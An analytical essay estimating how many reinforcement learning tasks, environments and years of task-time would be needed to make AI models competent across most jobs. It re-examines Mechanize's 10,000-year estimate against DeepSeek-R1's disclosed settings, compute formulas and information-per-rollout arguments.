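# How much task data and how many environments reinforcement learning would need to make AI competent across most jobs

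## Tasks, environments and the units in which they are counted

In reinforcement learning, an AI model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. AI companies apply this method to language models after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and environment-building startups for the research group Epoch AI in early 2026. They report that mathematics and programming tasks came first and that demand is now growing for office tasks, such as filing expense reports or updating customer records.

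That expansion raises the question of how many tasks, in how many settings, would make a model competent in most jobs. Several authors have published estimates, but not all in the same unit, and the same training material can look small or enormous depending on the unit.

### How a model learns from a task

A task consists of a prompt, which tells the model what to achieve, and a grader, which scores the result. Mechanize, a company that builds tasks for AI labs, likens each one to a take-home assessment. For a math problem, the grader can be a reference answer, and for a programming problem, it can be a set of tests that the submitted code must pass. Work with no single right answer needs a judge, usually another language model that follows a written scoring guide. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) gives the example of health questions, for which OpenAI had more than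 260 physicians write the guides.

For each task the model produces several rollouts, meaning complete attempts. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, the training software then compares each rollout's score with the average for its group:

weight of a rollout = (its score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

The software changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the choices in that rollout become more likely if the weight is positive and less likely if it is negative. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one such run with 32 questions per step, 16 rollouts per question and 10,400 steps, or 1.6 passes over the data. These settings imply about 5.3 million rollouts on roughly 208,000 distinct questions.

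Suppose the model makes eight rollouts on one task and two succeed. With a score of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the group mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success gets a weight of 0.75 ÷ 0.43, or 1.73, and each failure gets −0.58. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives a shortcut for the success weight, which is the square root of the ratio of failures to successes. If only one rollout had succeeded, its weight would have been 2.65. A large weight on a lone success can help the model learn, but the success may be a lucky guess, which the algorithm would then reinforce more strongly than anything else in the group.

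If all eight attempts fail, the mean is 0, every score equals it, and every weight is 0, so the model uses computing time but learns nothing. The same happens if all eight succeed. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (Koyluoglu, 2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on a standard pool of 37,970 math problems. Before training, the model got either none or all of its eight attempts right on 51.4% of them, so about half the pool was useless to it at the start. Different problems would have been useless to a stronger or weaker model. The number of tasks in a collection is therefore not very informative without knowing which model will train on it.

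A group is wasted when all its rollouts score the same. If the pass rate, the share of rollouts on a task that succeed, is p and the group size is G, this happens with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. At a pass rate of 2%, about 85% of groups are wasted when the group size is 8, but only 27% when it is 64. Larger groups make harder tasks usable but require more computing.

Environment builders aim for a range of pass rates. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted at least 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. A task that no rollout solves may be impossible, unless a person has solved it without seeing the answer. For *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek similarly kept only the synthetic tasks that the model solved at least once in 100 attempts. *DRIFT* (2026) recommends pass rates between 20% and 80%, so that at least 80% of groups contain both successes and failures.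 Its floor is closer to the interviewees' than it looks, because larger groups can meet that requirement at lower pass rates. By the formula above, the minimum is about 18% with groups of 8 but only about 2.5% with groups of 64.

At the upper end, a lab might discard a task once its pass rate reaches about 70%, according to the same interviews. At that rate, a group of eight attempts still contains both successes and failures 94% of the time, so lack of signal cannot be the whole reason. Harder tasks are probably a better use of computing by then. Either way, tasks become less useful as the model improves, so a lab that wants to take a model from novice to expert in some line of work needs a supply of tasks of rising difficulty. Some tasks that are hopeless at the beginning become useful later.

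### What counts as an environment

Barber and Denain define an environment as the set of actions a model can take, together with the surroundings that determine their effects. One of their examples is a code repository, the folder of files that makes up a software project. The environment supplies the operating system, the project's files at a particular moment in its history, and the tools for editing and running them. A task might be to fix a bug, and the grader runs the project's tests. In another example, the environment is a working clone of Excel. A task might be to build a pivot table of revenue by region from raw data, and the grader compares the result with a reference solution.

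A single office-software clone might support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment commonly contains just one, because preparing a repository for a given bug takes fairly little work. Partly because of this difference, some people in the industry use "environment" for one software container with one task in it, and others use it for a whole collection of containers.

In *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) complain that researchers use "environment scaling" to mean collecting more attempts, writing more tasks or building new settings. They reserve the term for new settings, which must change the rules the model meets, such as the available actions or the way the surroundings respond. In *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) also count a new bug in the same repository as a new task, not a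 new environment. For them, a new environment needs either a new repository or a new set of tools around an old one. Their 128 software-engineering environments came from only 11 repositories.

At the other extreme, *WorkFactory* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a single figure, 112,686, for both tasks and environments. The models trained on this collection learned by imitating worked examples, not by reinforcement learning, but the counting problem is the same. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, was very probably counting this way too when it announced that it had trained its M2.5 model in "hundreds of thousands" of environments. Strict counts are far lower. *EnvSched* (2026) lists one synthetic collection with 85 environments and 953 tasks, and another with 191 environments and about 7,000 tasks.

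*DeepSeek-V3.2* uses both conventions. For bug fixing, DeepSeek counted tens of thousands of environments, one for each bug. For general office-style assignments, it counted 1,827 environments containing 4,417 tasks, or about 2.4 tasks each. It also trained on 50,275 search tasks that used real web-search tools, which could be counted as one environment or as 50,275.

The strict sense of "environment" is more useful for estimating how much material is still missing. In the loose sense, a hundredth task for an existing spreadsheet clone and a new clone of a hospital's records system each count as one more environment, even though they involve different work and different costs.

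### Five quantities and how far they diverge

Estimates of the training material needed for broad automation are given in five quantities: the number of distinct tasks, the number of distinct environments, task-time, building labor and money. Task-time is how long a person would need to do every distinct task once. Building labor is the time experts and engineers spend creating and checking the tasks and environments.

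A hypothetical collection contains 1,000 tasks spread over 20 environments. Each task would take a person 4 hours to complete and took 10 hours to build, including its share of the work on the environment.

| Quantity | Total | How it comes about |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct tasks | 1,000 | Plain count |
| Distinct environments | 20 | 50 tasks in each; 1,000 if every task counts as an environment |
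| Task-time | 4,000 hours | 1,000 × 4 hours, or 2 work-years |
| Building labor | 10,000 hours | 1,000 × 10 hours, or 5 work-years |
| Money | $200,000 to $2 million | At the $200 to $2,000 per task that Barber and Denain heard quoted |

Task-time and building labor are easy to confuse because both are measured in hours or years of human work, but either can change without the other. A typical task at Mechanize takes an engineer roughly a week to build, most of it spent making the grader robust and fair. At 40 hours per task, the same collection would need 20 work-years of building labor, but its task-time would still be 2 work-years. For DeepSeek's general assignments, an AI agent generated the data, tools, tasks and graders, which removes most of the human labor per task without changing the task-time. Knowing the task-time is therefore not enough to estimate how many experts a lab must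 hire.

Task-time also leaves out repetition. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025), published by Mechanize, assumes 64 rollouts per task and five uses of each task across research and production runs. (It attributes the group size of 64 to DeepSeek-R1, although DeepSeek's own figure is 16.) With these assumptions, the 1,000 tasks would generate 320,000 rollouts. If each task would take a person 4 hours, the model would get the equivalent of 640 work-years of practice from tasks that a person could complete once in two work-years.

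A further trap is the word "year". Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, also published by Mechanize, put the training data for DeepSeek-R1 at about 600,000 math problems of five minutes each, and call this about six years of continuous human effort. The total is 50,000 hours, so they are dividing by the 8,760 hours in a calendar year, with no allowance for sleep or weekends. An employee works about 2,000 hours a year, and for that employee the same problems would take 25 years. (The number of problems is itself open to doubt, since the settings DeepSeek published for its first run imply about a third as many.)

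A continuous year contains 4.4 times as many hours as a work-year, which matters when comparing task-time with the effort spent on real projects. Barnett and colleagues compare a training requirement of roughly 10,000 years of task-time with software such as Windows Server 2008 and the game GTA V, each of which they estimate took around 10,000 years of cumulative human effort. Their task-time figure is in continuous years, but estimates of project effort normally use work-years. If these do, the training requirement is about 44,000 work-years, equivalent to more than four such projects. That difference is tolerable in an estimate that aims only for the right order of magnitude, but not in workforce planning.

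### What "competent across most jobs" might mean

All five quantities measure input, but an estimate also needs a target. Broad job competence could reasonably mean that a model can do most of the tasks in most occupations that can be done on a computer, to a standard an employer would accept. Each part of this definition can be interpreted in different ways. For instance, "most tasks" could mean most kinds of task or most working hours, and a job in which the model handles 90% of the hours may still need a person for the rest.

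Authors rarely specify how well an AI must perform to count as competent. Mechanize describes its aim as "comprehensively automating work" without giving a required success rate, and Barnett and colleagues refer to robust performance regardless of the task. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* is more definite. Its Remote Labor Index counts a freelance project as automated only if human evaluators judge the AI's work to be at least as good as a paid professional's. By that standard, Anthropic's Fable 5 completed 15.8% of projects in mid-2026, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the index first appeared. But much of an employee's work, unlike these freelance projects, has no brief or deliverable.

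The number of tasks needed depends on what success rate counts as competence. Builders may retire a task at a pass rate of about 70%, but few employers would keep a bookkeeper who got three assignments in ten wrong. Training on harder tasks will presumably raise the success rate on easier ones, but how much has to be measured. Reaching 70% in an occupation could take far fewer tasks than reaching 99%, and if an estimate doesn't specify a success rate, readers can't tell which of the two it refers to.

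## Working back from the computing budget: the ten-thousand-year estimate

An estimate can avoid the question of success rates by starting from a computing budget. In June 2025, Barnett and colleagues estimated that a developer would need about 10,000 years of task-time to use as much computing on reinforcement learning as leading developers then used on pretraining. Their company, Mechanize, sells training tasks and so benefits from a large estimate, but anyone can check most of the inputs.

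The paper chose this target for economic reasons. It argues that computing dominates the cost of training, so raising reinforcement learning to the level of pretraining would improve models a great deal without adding much to overall costs. That is doubtful if "overall costs" means the cost of the final model, because matching pretraining would double the computing that goes into it. The claim is more plausible if it means a developer's whole research budget. Epoch AI found that final training runs made up a minority of the research and development computing that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed in early 2026.

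### Six years multiplied by a thousand

Barnett and colleagues begin with the six continuous years of task-time (5.7 before rounding) that they attribute to DeepSeek-R1, based on 600,000 math problems at five minutes each. They estimate that R1's reinforcement learning used about 6 × 10²³ operations, where an operation is one addition or multiplication. A run on the scale of frontier pretraining would use about 6 × 10²⁶, a thousand times as many. If group sizes and the number of passes over the data stay similar, that run would require a thousand times the task-time, or about 6,000 years. They give 10,000 years as the likely order of magnitude.

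The unrounded product is 25,000 work-years and the rounded one is 44,000. Rounding therefore adds almost 19,000 work-years, which is harmless if the reader treats the estimate only as an order of magnitude.

The multiplication works only if each hour of task-time keeps using the same amount of computing, here 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. That amount depends on the model's size, how much text it writes per attempt and how many attempts it makes. Barnett and colleagues warn that group sizes and passes could rise or fall, and that they have little data on this. They don't discuss the model's size or the length of its attempts, which can change the answer just as much.

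### How much a run can absorb and how much a model needs

The result estimates how much training material a large run can use, not how much a model needs to become competent, because the calculation includes nothing about jobs or levels of skill. Doubling the budget would double the result, even though accounting would be no harder to learn.

A more efficient algorithm would raise the estimate, even though the model would need less practice. If a new method learned as much from 32 attempts at a task as the old one learned from 64, the same budget would cover twice as many tasks, and the calculation would give twice the task-time.

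Barnett and colleagues are at first careful to describe their 10,000 years only as what it would take to reach a certain level of spending. Later in the essay, however, they write that a model needs "tens of thousands of years of task experience" to perform robustly on any kind of task. This claim about need rests on their analogy with GPT-3 and on the hope that broad training generalizes.

The two quantities are still connected, because a developer with 6 × 10²⁶ operations to use and only a few thousand tasks would have to repeat those tasks many times, and a task stops being useful once the model solves it on every attempt. The calculation therefore gives a rough idea of when a developer would run out of tasks before computing. The model might become competent long before that point, or it might need more than one such run.

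### Checking the inputs against DeepSeek's paper

The figure of 6 × 10²³ operations probably came from an earlier calculation by Epoch AI, which gives the same result. DeepSeek's first account of R1 left out some settings, so Epoch AI filled them in from DeepSeek's previous work. It assumed 8,000 training steps with 1,024 questions per step, 64 rollouts per question and an average of 4,000 tokens per rollout. (A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.) R1 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and Epoch AI allowed eight operations per parameter per token. Multiplying these numbers gives about 6 × 10²³.

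Epoch AI called the number of questions and rollouts per step its biggest source of uncertainty, and suggested that its result might be too high by a factor of two. The later version of *DeepSeek-R1* gives settings that show the error was much larger. Each step had 512 rollouts instead of 65,536, and the whole run had about 5.3 million, roughly a hundredth of the 524 million in Epoch AI's calculation.

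The figure of 600,000 problems is also a misreading. *DeepSeek-R1* reports about 600,000 reasoning samples, but they come from a different stage, in which the model learned by imitating written answers. DeepSeek had a partly trained model answer each question several times and kept the correct answers, so one question could supply several samples. Only about 395,000 of the samples were math. About 211,000 were programming, and small numbers were science and logic.

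For the reinforcement learning itself, the paper lists 80,000 tasks with checkable answers: 26,000 math questions, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. Another 66,000 prompts, graded by other models, trained the model to be helpful and harmless. This list doesn't match the settings for R1-Zero, the first of DeepSeek's two reinforcement learning runs, which imply 208,000 distinct questions. R1-Zero may have drawn on a larger pool. Both the listed total and the 208,000 are far below 600,000.

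DeepSeek also disclosed how long its chips ran, which allows an independent check on the computing. The R1-Zero run used 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours, or 101,000 chip-hours, and the later run that produced R1 took another 41,000. At the paper's assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the two runs cost $284,000. Scientific American reported in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that these costs became public only with the peer-reviewed version in September 2025, so they weren't available to Mechanize in June.

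An H800 can perform at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at the usual 16-bit precision. Even at that speed, 101,000 chip-hours would come to 3.6 × 10²³ operations, less than the 6 × 10²³ in the estimate. Real runs are much slower. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Epoch AI assumes that reinforcement learning achieves 5% to 20% of the maximum speed, which would put R1-Zero between 1.8 × 10²² and 7.2 × 10²² operations.

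Counting rollouts gives an even lower estimate of 0.6 × 10²² to 1.3 × 10²² operations, based on 5.3 million rollouts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens each. Epoch AI read the 4,000-token average from DeepSeek's charts, and the model reached roughly 8,000 tokens near the end of training. The two methods may disagree because the average rollout was longer than assumed here, or because chips sat idle while the longest rollouts finished. Both estimates are well below the original figure.

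The table repeats the Mechanize calculation with the disclosed settings, keeping the assumption of five minutes per problem.

| | June 2025 estimate | Corrected, from chip-hours | Corrected, from rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct problems | 600,000 | 208,000 | 208,000 |
| Task-time in continuous years | 5.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Operations used | 6 × 10²³ | 1.8 to 7.2 × 10²² | 0.6 to 1.3 × 10²² |
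| Increase needed to reach 6 × 10²⁶ | 1,000-fold | 8,300- to 33,000-fold | 48,000- to 95,000-fold |
| Resulting continuous years | 5,700 | 16,000 to 66,000 | 94,000 to 190,000 |
| Resulting work-years | 25,000 | 72,000 to 290,000 | 410,000 to 820,000 |

Counting too many problems made the original answer too high, but overstating the computing had a larger effect and made it too low. The corrected answer is between 3 and 33 times the original. If the pool held only 80,000 questions, every corrected figure in the last two rows would shrink by about 60%, and the lowest would be 6,300 continuous years, close to the original.

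The five-minute average is also a guess, and doubling it would double the result. DeepSeek's math problems range from regional contests to international Olympiads, where contestants get four and a half hours for three problems. Many of the multiple-choice questions probably take a couple of minutes.

The corrected figures assume that a developer copies the R1-Zero recipe at enormous scale, with short answers and only about 26 attempts at each problem (16 rollouts times 1.6 passes), so they do not show that a large run now needs 100,000 years of task-time. The original estimate combined 600,000 problems with Epoch AI's computing figure, which implied about 870 attempts at each problem. Mechanize's later assumption of 64 rollouts and five uses gives 320. The published 6,000 years may therefore be closer than the corrected figures to what a modern run needs, but only because the errors happened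 to imply heavier use of each task.

### A formula for any budget

It is easier to see what drives the answer if we drop the comparison with R1 and calculate the number of tasks directly:

distinct tasks = compute ÷ (8 × active parameters × tokens per rollout × group size × passes)

Active parameters are those the model uses to process a given token, and in many current models they are a small part of the total. Multiplying the last two terms gives the number of attempts the model makes at each task.

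The 8 covers both writing a token and learning from it. Writing one takes about two operations per active parameter. Learning from it takes about six, of which two go to running the model over the text again and four to working out how each parameter should change. (For R1, Epoch AI arrived at the same total differently. It allowed four operations for writing, because of the way DeepSeek's design handles earlier text, and four for learning.)

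Suppose the computing budget is 6 × 10²⁶ operations, and a model with 100 billion active parameters makes five passes over the tasks, with 64 rollouts of 500,000 tokens per task in each pass. One rollout takes 4 × 10¹⁷ operations, so the 320 rollouts on each task take 1.28 × 10²⁰, and the budget covers about 4.7 million tasks. If each task would take a person four hours, the total is 18.75 million hours of human work, which is about 2,100 continuous years or 9,400 work-years.

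The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time by a factor of ten, with the others held at the values just given. The exception is the lower figure for passes, which stops at 1 because the model has to attempt a task at least once to train on it.

| Input | Low value | Tasks | Work-years | High value | Tasks | Work-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 6 × 10²⁵ | 470,000 | 940 | 6 × 10²⁷ | 47 million | 94,000 |
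| Active parameters | 10 billion | 47 million | 94,000 | 1 trillion | 470,000 | 940 |
| Tokens per rollout | 50,000 | 47 million | 94,000 | 5 million | 470,000 | 940 |
| Group size | 6.4 | 47 million | 94,000 | 640 | 470,000 | 940 |
| Passes | 1 | 23 million | 47,000 | 50 | 470,000 | 940 |
| Human hours per task | 0.4 | 4.7 million | 940 | 40 | 4.7 million | 94,000 |

Because the formula only multiplies and divides, a tenfold error in any input becomes a tenfold error in the answer. Smaller errors also compound. If each of the five inputs to the number of tasks is typically off by a factor of three either way, with independent errors, the result will typically be off by a factor of about 12.

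Tasks that take a person longer usually take the model more tokens too, so varying the two inputs separately is somewhat misleading. The total task-time a given budget covers depends on their ratio, the number of tokens the model writes for each hour a person would need. This is 125,000 in the worked example. For R1-Zero, with five-minute problems and answers of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, it was between 48,000 and 96,000. These figures are surprisingly close, considering that one set of tasks is about fifty times as long as the other. If the ratio is fairly stable, we can estimate total task-time from a budget more reliably than the number of tasks, and Mechanize was right to calculate in years of task-time.

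Rollouts could easily be longer than the 500,000 tokens in the example. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, suggests 1 million output tokens as a reasonable guess for tasks at the edge of what current systems can do. That would halve the number of tasks to 2.3 million. The same essay points out that a pass-or-fail score gives the model at most one bit of information per attempt. On that basis, the 1.5 billion rollouts in the example would yield less than 200 megabytes, so the model may learn rather little from each hour of practice.

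For long tasks, the 8 is also a lower limit, so the resulting number of tasks is an upper limit. Besides using its parameters, a model has to look back at the text so far, and this takes more computing as the text grows. According to Epoch AI, looking back takes as much computing as using the parameters at around 5,000 tokens of earlier text in DeepSeek's design, and at around 50,000 in Meta's Llama 3 70B. In a rollout of 500,000 tokens, the average token has 250,000 before it. With a design like Llama's and no shortcuts, the computing per token would be about six times what the formula allows, and the budget would cover fewer than 800,000 tasks. Developers do reduce this extra computing, for example by letting the model look at only part of the earlier text or by dividing a long job into shorter stretches.

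The formula also leaves out the computing that graders use, which may be substantial when the grader is a large model. If the five passes include research runs, as Mechanize assumed, the budget must also cover those runs. A developer that uses 6 × 10²⁶ operations on the final run alone, and uses each task only once in that run, could train on five times as many tasks.

### What developers have spent since the estimate

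R1 was trained with very little reinforcement learning by the standard Mechanize had in mind. By Epoch AI's figures, pretraining its base model took about 2.66 million chip-hours, and the two reinforcement learning runs together took about 5% as much.

Reinforcement learning was also a small fraction of OpenAI's total training cost at the time of o1 and o3, the company's first reasoning models, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). It seems to have grown a good deal afterwards. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months its gains came from training after pretraining, with more and more computing used for reinforcement learning.

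Cursor, which makes a coding tool, apparently used more computing on the later training of its model Composer 1.5 than had gone into pretraining the base model. This comes from a secondhand report in Digital Applied (2026), a commercial blog, and the comparison doesn't show how much computing Cursor used. Nathan Lambert, who leads the research organization Trillium Labs, offers a less specific comparison in his November talk *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026). He likened the rising cost of training after pretraining to the situation in early 2023, when pretraining itself was moving out of reach for most researchers.

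The most useful number comes from Anthropic, which disclosed in December 2026 that it had trained most of the Claude models released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, reports a clarification that this total includes reinforcement learning. The June 2025 estimate was based on 6 × 10²⁶ operations for reinforcement learning alone, which is at least six times too high for these models.

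The word "most" leaves room for larger runs. In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov thinks the statement allows a higher figure for Fable, Anthropic's strongest line of models, and guesses that the company's next big pretraining run will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations. Other developers may also use more computing. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors.

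Most of the other inputs have changed in ways that reduce the number of tasks. Models have probably grown. Nesov guesses that the Opus 4 models have about 450 billion active parameters, compared with 37 billion for R1. Rollouts have become longer as training has moved from math problems to office and programming work. Groups may also be larger. R1 used 16 rollouts per group, while the environment builders Barber and Denain interviewed mentioned 64 or 128.

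One trend in the other direction is that newer models need fewer tokens for a given problem. Epoch AI found that to reach about 27% accuracy on FrontierMath, a set of difficult math problems, o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million in December. But developers train a model mostly on tasks it can't yet do reliably, so savings on old tasks may disappear as harder ones replace them.

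To see how much these changes could affect the answer, suppose that a 2026 model had 450 billion active parameters and spent 5 × 10²⁵ operations on reinforcement learning, half of Anthropic's upper limit. With the other inputs as in the worked example, the run could use about 87,000 tasks. At four hours each, that is 40 continuous years or 170 work-years. Both the even split and the number of parameters are guesses, but 40 years is 250 times less than 10,000. If reinforcement learning instead received the 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations that Nesov expects for Anthropic's next pretraining run, the same model could use 2.6 million tasks, or about 1,200 continuous years. A model built with that much computing would probably also have more active parameters, which would lower the number of years again.

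Capabilities have risen without budgets as large as Mechanize projected. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had nearly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning stage. The gains must therefore have come largely from later training, though the scores don't show how much was due to additional computing and how much to better tasks or methods.

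IT之家 reports that McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms. Epoch AI thinks reinforcement learning has probably become considerably more efficient since o1 and o3, largely through better and more varied tasks, although it describes the public data as thin. If that is right, then since June 2025 a budget-based estimate has become a less reliable guide to how much task data is needed, because models now learn more from each computing operation and the formula doesn't account for this.

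## Comparison with the data used in pretraining

Before reinforcement learning starts, a model has already learned from a far larger amount of text in pretraining. Barnett and colleagues compare R1's six years of math problems with the text used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. They say that text would take tens of thousands of years to write. Pretraining text and tasks also differ in where they come from and in how much the model can learn from each token.

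### The time it would take to write the text

Barnett and colleagues don't state a writing speed, but a typing speed can stand in for it. Dhakal, Feit and colleagues recorded 168,000 volunteers typing for *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (2018). The volunteers averaged 52 words per minute, according to Discover's *Young People on Cellphones Are Catching Up to Their Parents' Keyboard Typing Speeds*.

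The tokens also have to be converted into words. *Towards Faster Language Model Inference Using Mixture-of-Experts Flow Matching* (2026) describes a collection of 8.7 million web and encyclopedia texts that average 501 words and 770 tokens, or 0.65 words per token. For GPT-3, this gives:

300 billion tokens × 0.65 = 195 billion words

195 billion words ÷ 52 words per minute = 3.75 billion minutes, or 62.5 million hours

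That is 7,100 continuous years, or 31,000 work-years. "Tens of thousands" is therefore right in work-years, but the six years for R1 are continuous years. The volunteers were copying sentences, which is faster than composing them. At 18 words per minute, the text would take about 21,000 continuous years to compose.

Typing tests usually count every five characters as a word, so the result can also be checked by counting characters. *What Survives a Loop?* (2026) uses 0.24 tokens per byte of prose, and a byte is roughly one character. At that rate, GPT-3's text would contain 250 billion five-character words and take 9,100 years of continuous typing.

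Recent models use much more text. *Motif 3* (2026) reports pretraining on about 12.5 trillion tokens. These tokens hold more text than usual, so the total is equivalent to more than 15 trillion of other models' tokens. That is 50 times as much text as GPT-3 used.

| Training material | Continuous years | Work-years |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's text, typed at 52 words per minute | 7,100 | 31,000 |
| Motif 3's text, typed at the same speed | 360,000 | 1.6 million |
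| R1-Zero's problems, at five minutes each | 2.0 | 8.7 |
| Tasks for a very large run, as estimated by Barnett and colleagues | 10,000 | 44,000 |

Even 10,000 years of tasks would be about 3% of the time needed to type a recent model's pretraining text. Yet the two could use similar amounts of computing, because reinforcement learning processes far more tokens for each human hour. An hour of typing produces about 4,800 tokens, which pretraining may use only once or a few times. In the previous section's example, an hour of task-time leads to 320 rollouts of 125,000 tokens each, or 40 million in total.

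Typing time is also a crude measure of the effort behind a text. A scientific paper might take a day to type and a year to research, while a lot of web text is boilerplate that nobody typed. The comparison gives a sense of scale, but it doesn't imply that a model needs 360,000 years of tasks.

### Text already existed, but most tasks have to be made

People wrote almost all of the text used in pretraining for other purposes. *What Survives a Loop?* reports that GPT-2 learned from 40 gigabytes of text in more than 8 million documents. Developers pay to collect and filter such text, but they don't pay for the writing. They also don't have to build a grader, because the text contains the right answer to every prediction.

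Ordinary work doesn't leave behind training tasks in the same way. In a week, an accountant produces spreadsheets and emails, but not a self-contained assignment, a copy of every file as it stood at the start, or a test that separates good work from bad. A person or a model has to create the assignment, the copy and the test. Barnett and colleagues compare this to having to write all the training text by hand before every pretraining run.

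They propose "replication training", in which a model rebuilds an existing piece of software from a detailed specification and the grader checks whether the copy behaves like the original. This would use the software already on the internet, much as pretraining uses text. They acknowledge that thorough tests still require substantial engineering and that programmers seldom have to copy software exactly. It is also hard to see how the method would extend to jobs such as negotiating a contract, where the grader would have no original program to compare against.

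### Information per rollout

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. More generally, an outcome with probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so unlikely outcomes carry more. If a model passes a task with probability p, a success carries −log₂ p bits and a failure carries −log₂(1 − p). Weighting each by how often it happens gives the average information per rollout, known as the entropy:

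H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At a pass rate of 10%, for example, a success carries 3.32 bits and a failure carries 0.15, so the average is 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.15, or 0.47 bits.

| Pass rate | Bits from a success | Bits from a failure | Average bits per rollout | Rollouts per bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 10% | 3.32 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| 1% | 6.64 | 0.014 | 0.081 | 12 |

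The formula is symmetric, so a task the model passes 99% of the time is as uninformative as one it passes 1% of the time. Training for very high reliability on tasks the model can already do therefore takes many attempts.

Next-token prediction gives the model something to learn from at every token. In an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the philosopher Toby Ord writes that each token can provide at most about 16 bits of information, the amount needed to pick one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000. Most tokens are fairly predictable once the model has learned some language, and he estimates that they provide about 3 bits each for most of pretraining. A pass-or-fail rollout of 10,000 tokens provides at most 1 bit in total, which is 30,000 times less per token than in pretraining. For a rollout of a million tokens, it is 3 million times less.

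In *LoRA Without Regret*, the AI company Thinking Machines applies the same reasoning to a whole training run. It calculates that R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts carried at most 5.3 million bits, which is less than a megabyte. At 3 bits per token, Motif 3's pretraining text would have carried about 37 trillion bits.

Ord treats these as upper limits on what a model could learn, not as measurements of what it does learn. Graders that give partial credit can provide more than one bit, though he doubts that a model could use more than a few.

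### Why a few bits can be enough

Reinforcement learning works much better than one would expect from these numbers. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay that its author calls speculative, notes that large improvements can appear within ten training steps. It suggests this is because most of the information in pretraining text, such as which of several equivalent words a writer chose, is irrelevant to succeeding at a given task, whereas the little information in a score all concerns success.

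*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) tested how small a change to a model can be and still help. Using reinforcement learning to adjust only 13 numbers (26 bytes) in a model with about 7.6 billion parameters raised its score on GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems, from 76% to 91%. Adjusting the same 13 numbers by training the model to imitate written solutions raised the score only to 83%.

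The GSM8K result probably exaggerates what the model learned, because in the same paper the model scored 88% before this training under a different setup. The results across six math tests are more convincing. Training 196 parameters raised the average score from 40.3% to 53.2%, compared with 55.2% from training every parameter. Morris and colleagues also mention that the pretraining data for these models, from Alibaba's Qwen family, may have included similar problems.

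The number of distinct tasks can also be tiny. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen math model on a single problem. Its score on MATH500, a standard set of 500 problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as when they trained it on 1,209 problems that included this one. Training on another single problem, about the wind pressure on a sail, worked well even though the model could already do nearly all of it and the reference answer was slightly wrong (12.8 instead of 12.7).

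A model can't learn high-school mathematics from one problem about a sail, so it must have known most of the mathematics already. Part of the gain came from putting answers in the expected format. Wang and colleagues also raised the score by about 27 points without a grader, by training the model only to vary its output more.

Training on a single problem still took a lot of computing. The model attempted the problem 1,024 times per step, and its scores on other problems kept improving long after it had mastered this one. It began to overfit after about 1,400 steps, by which point it had made about 1.4 million attempts at a problem that would take a person a few minutes.

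How far this carries over to other jobs depends on whether reinforcement learning can teach a model anything new. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes a prominent view that it mainly increases the frequency of successful behavior that the pretrained model already shows occasionally. The evidence is mixed. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that training on math often made a model more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt, but less likely to solve it at least once in 1,024 attempts. On a task called BoxNet, which the original model rarely solved, both measures improved, and the share solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%.

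Cheng and colleagues also compared the strategies the model used before and after training. The trained model used fewer per question (2.66 on average, down from 3.24), but 12.7% of its answers followed a strategy that hadn't appeared in the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. Sixteen attempts is a small sample, so the original model may also have been capable of many of these strategies.

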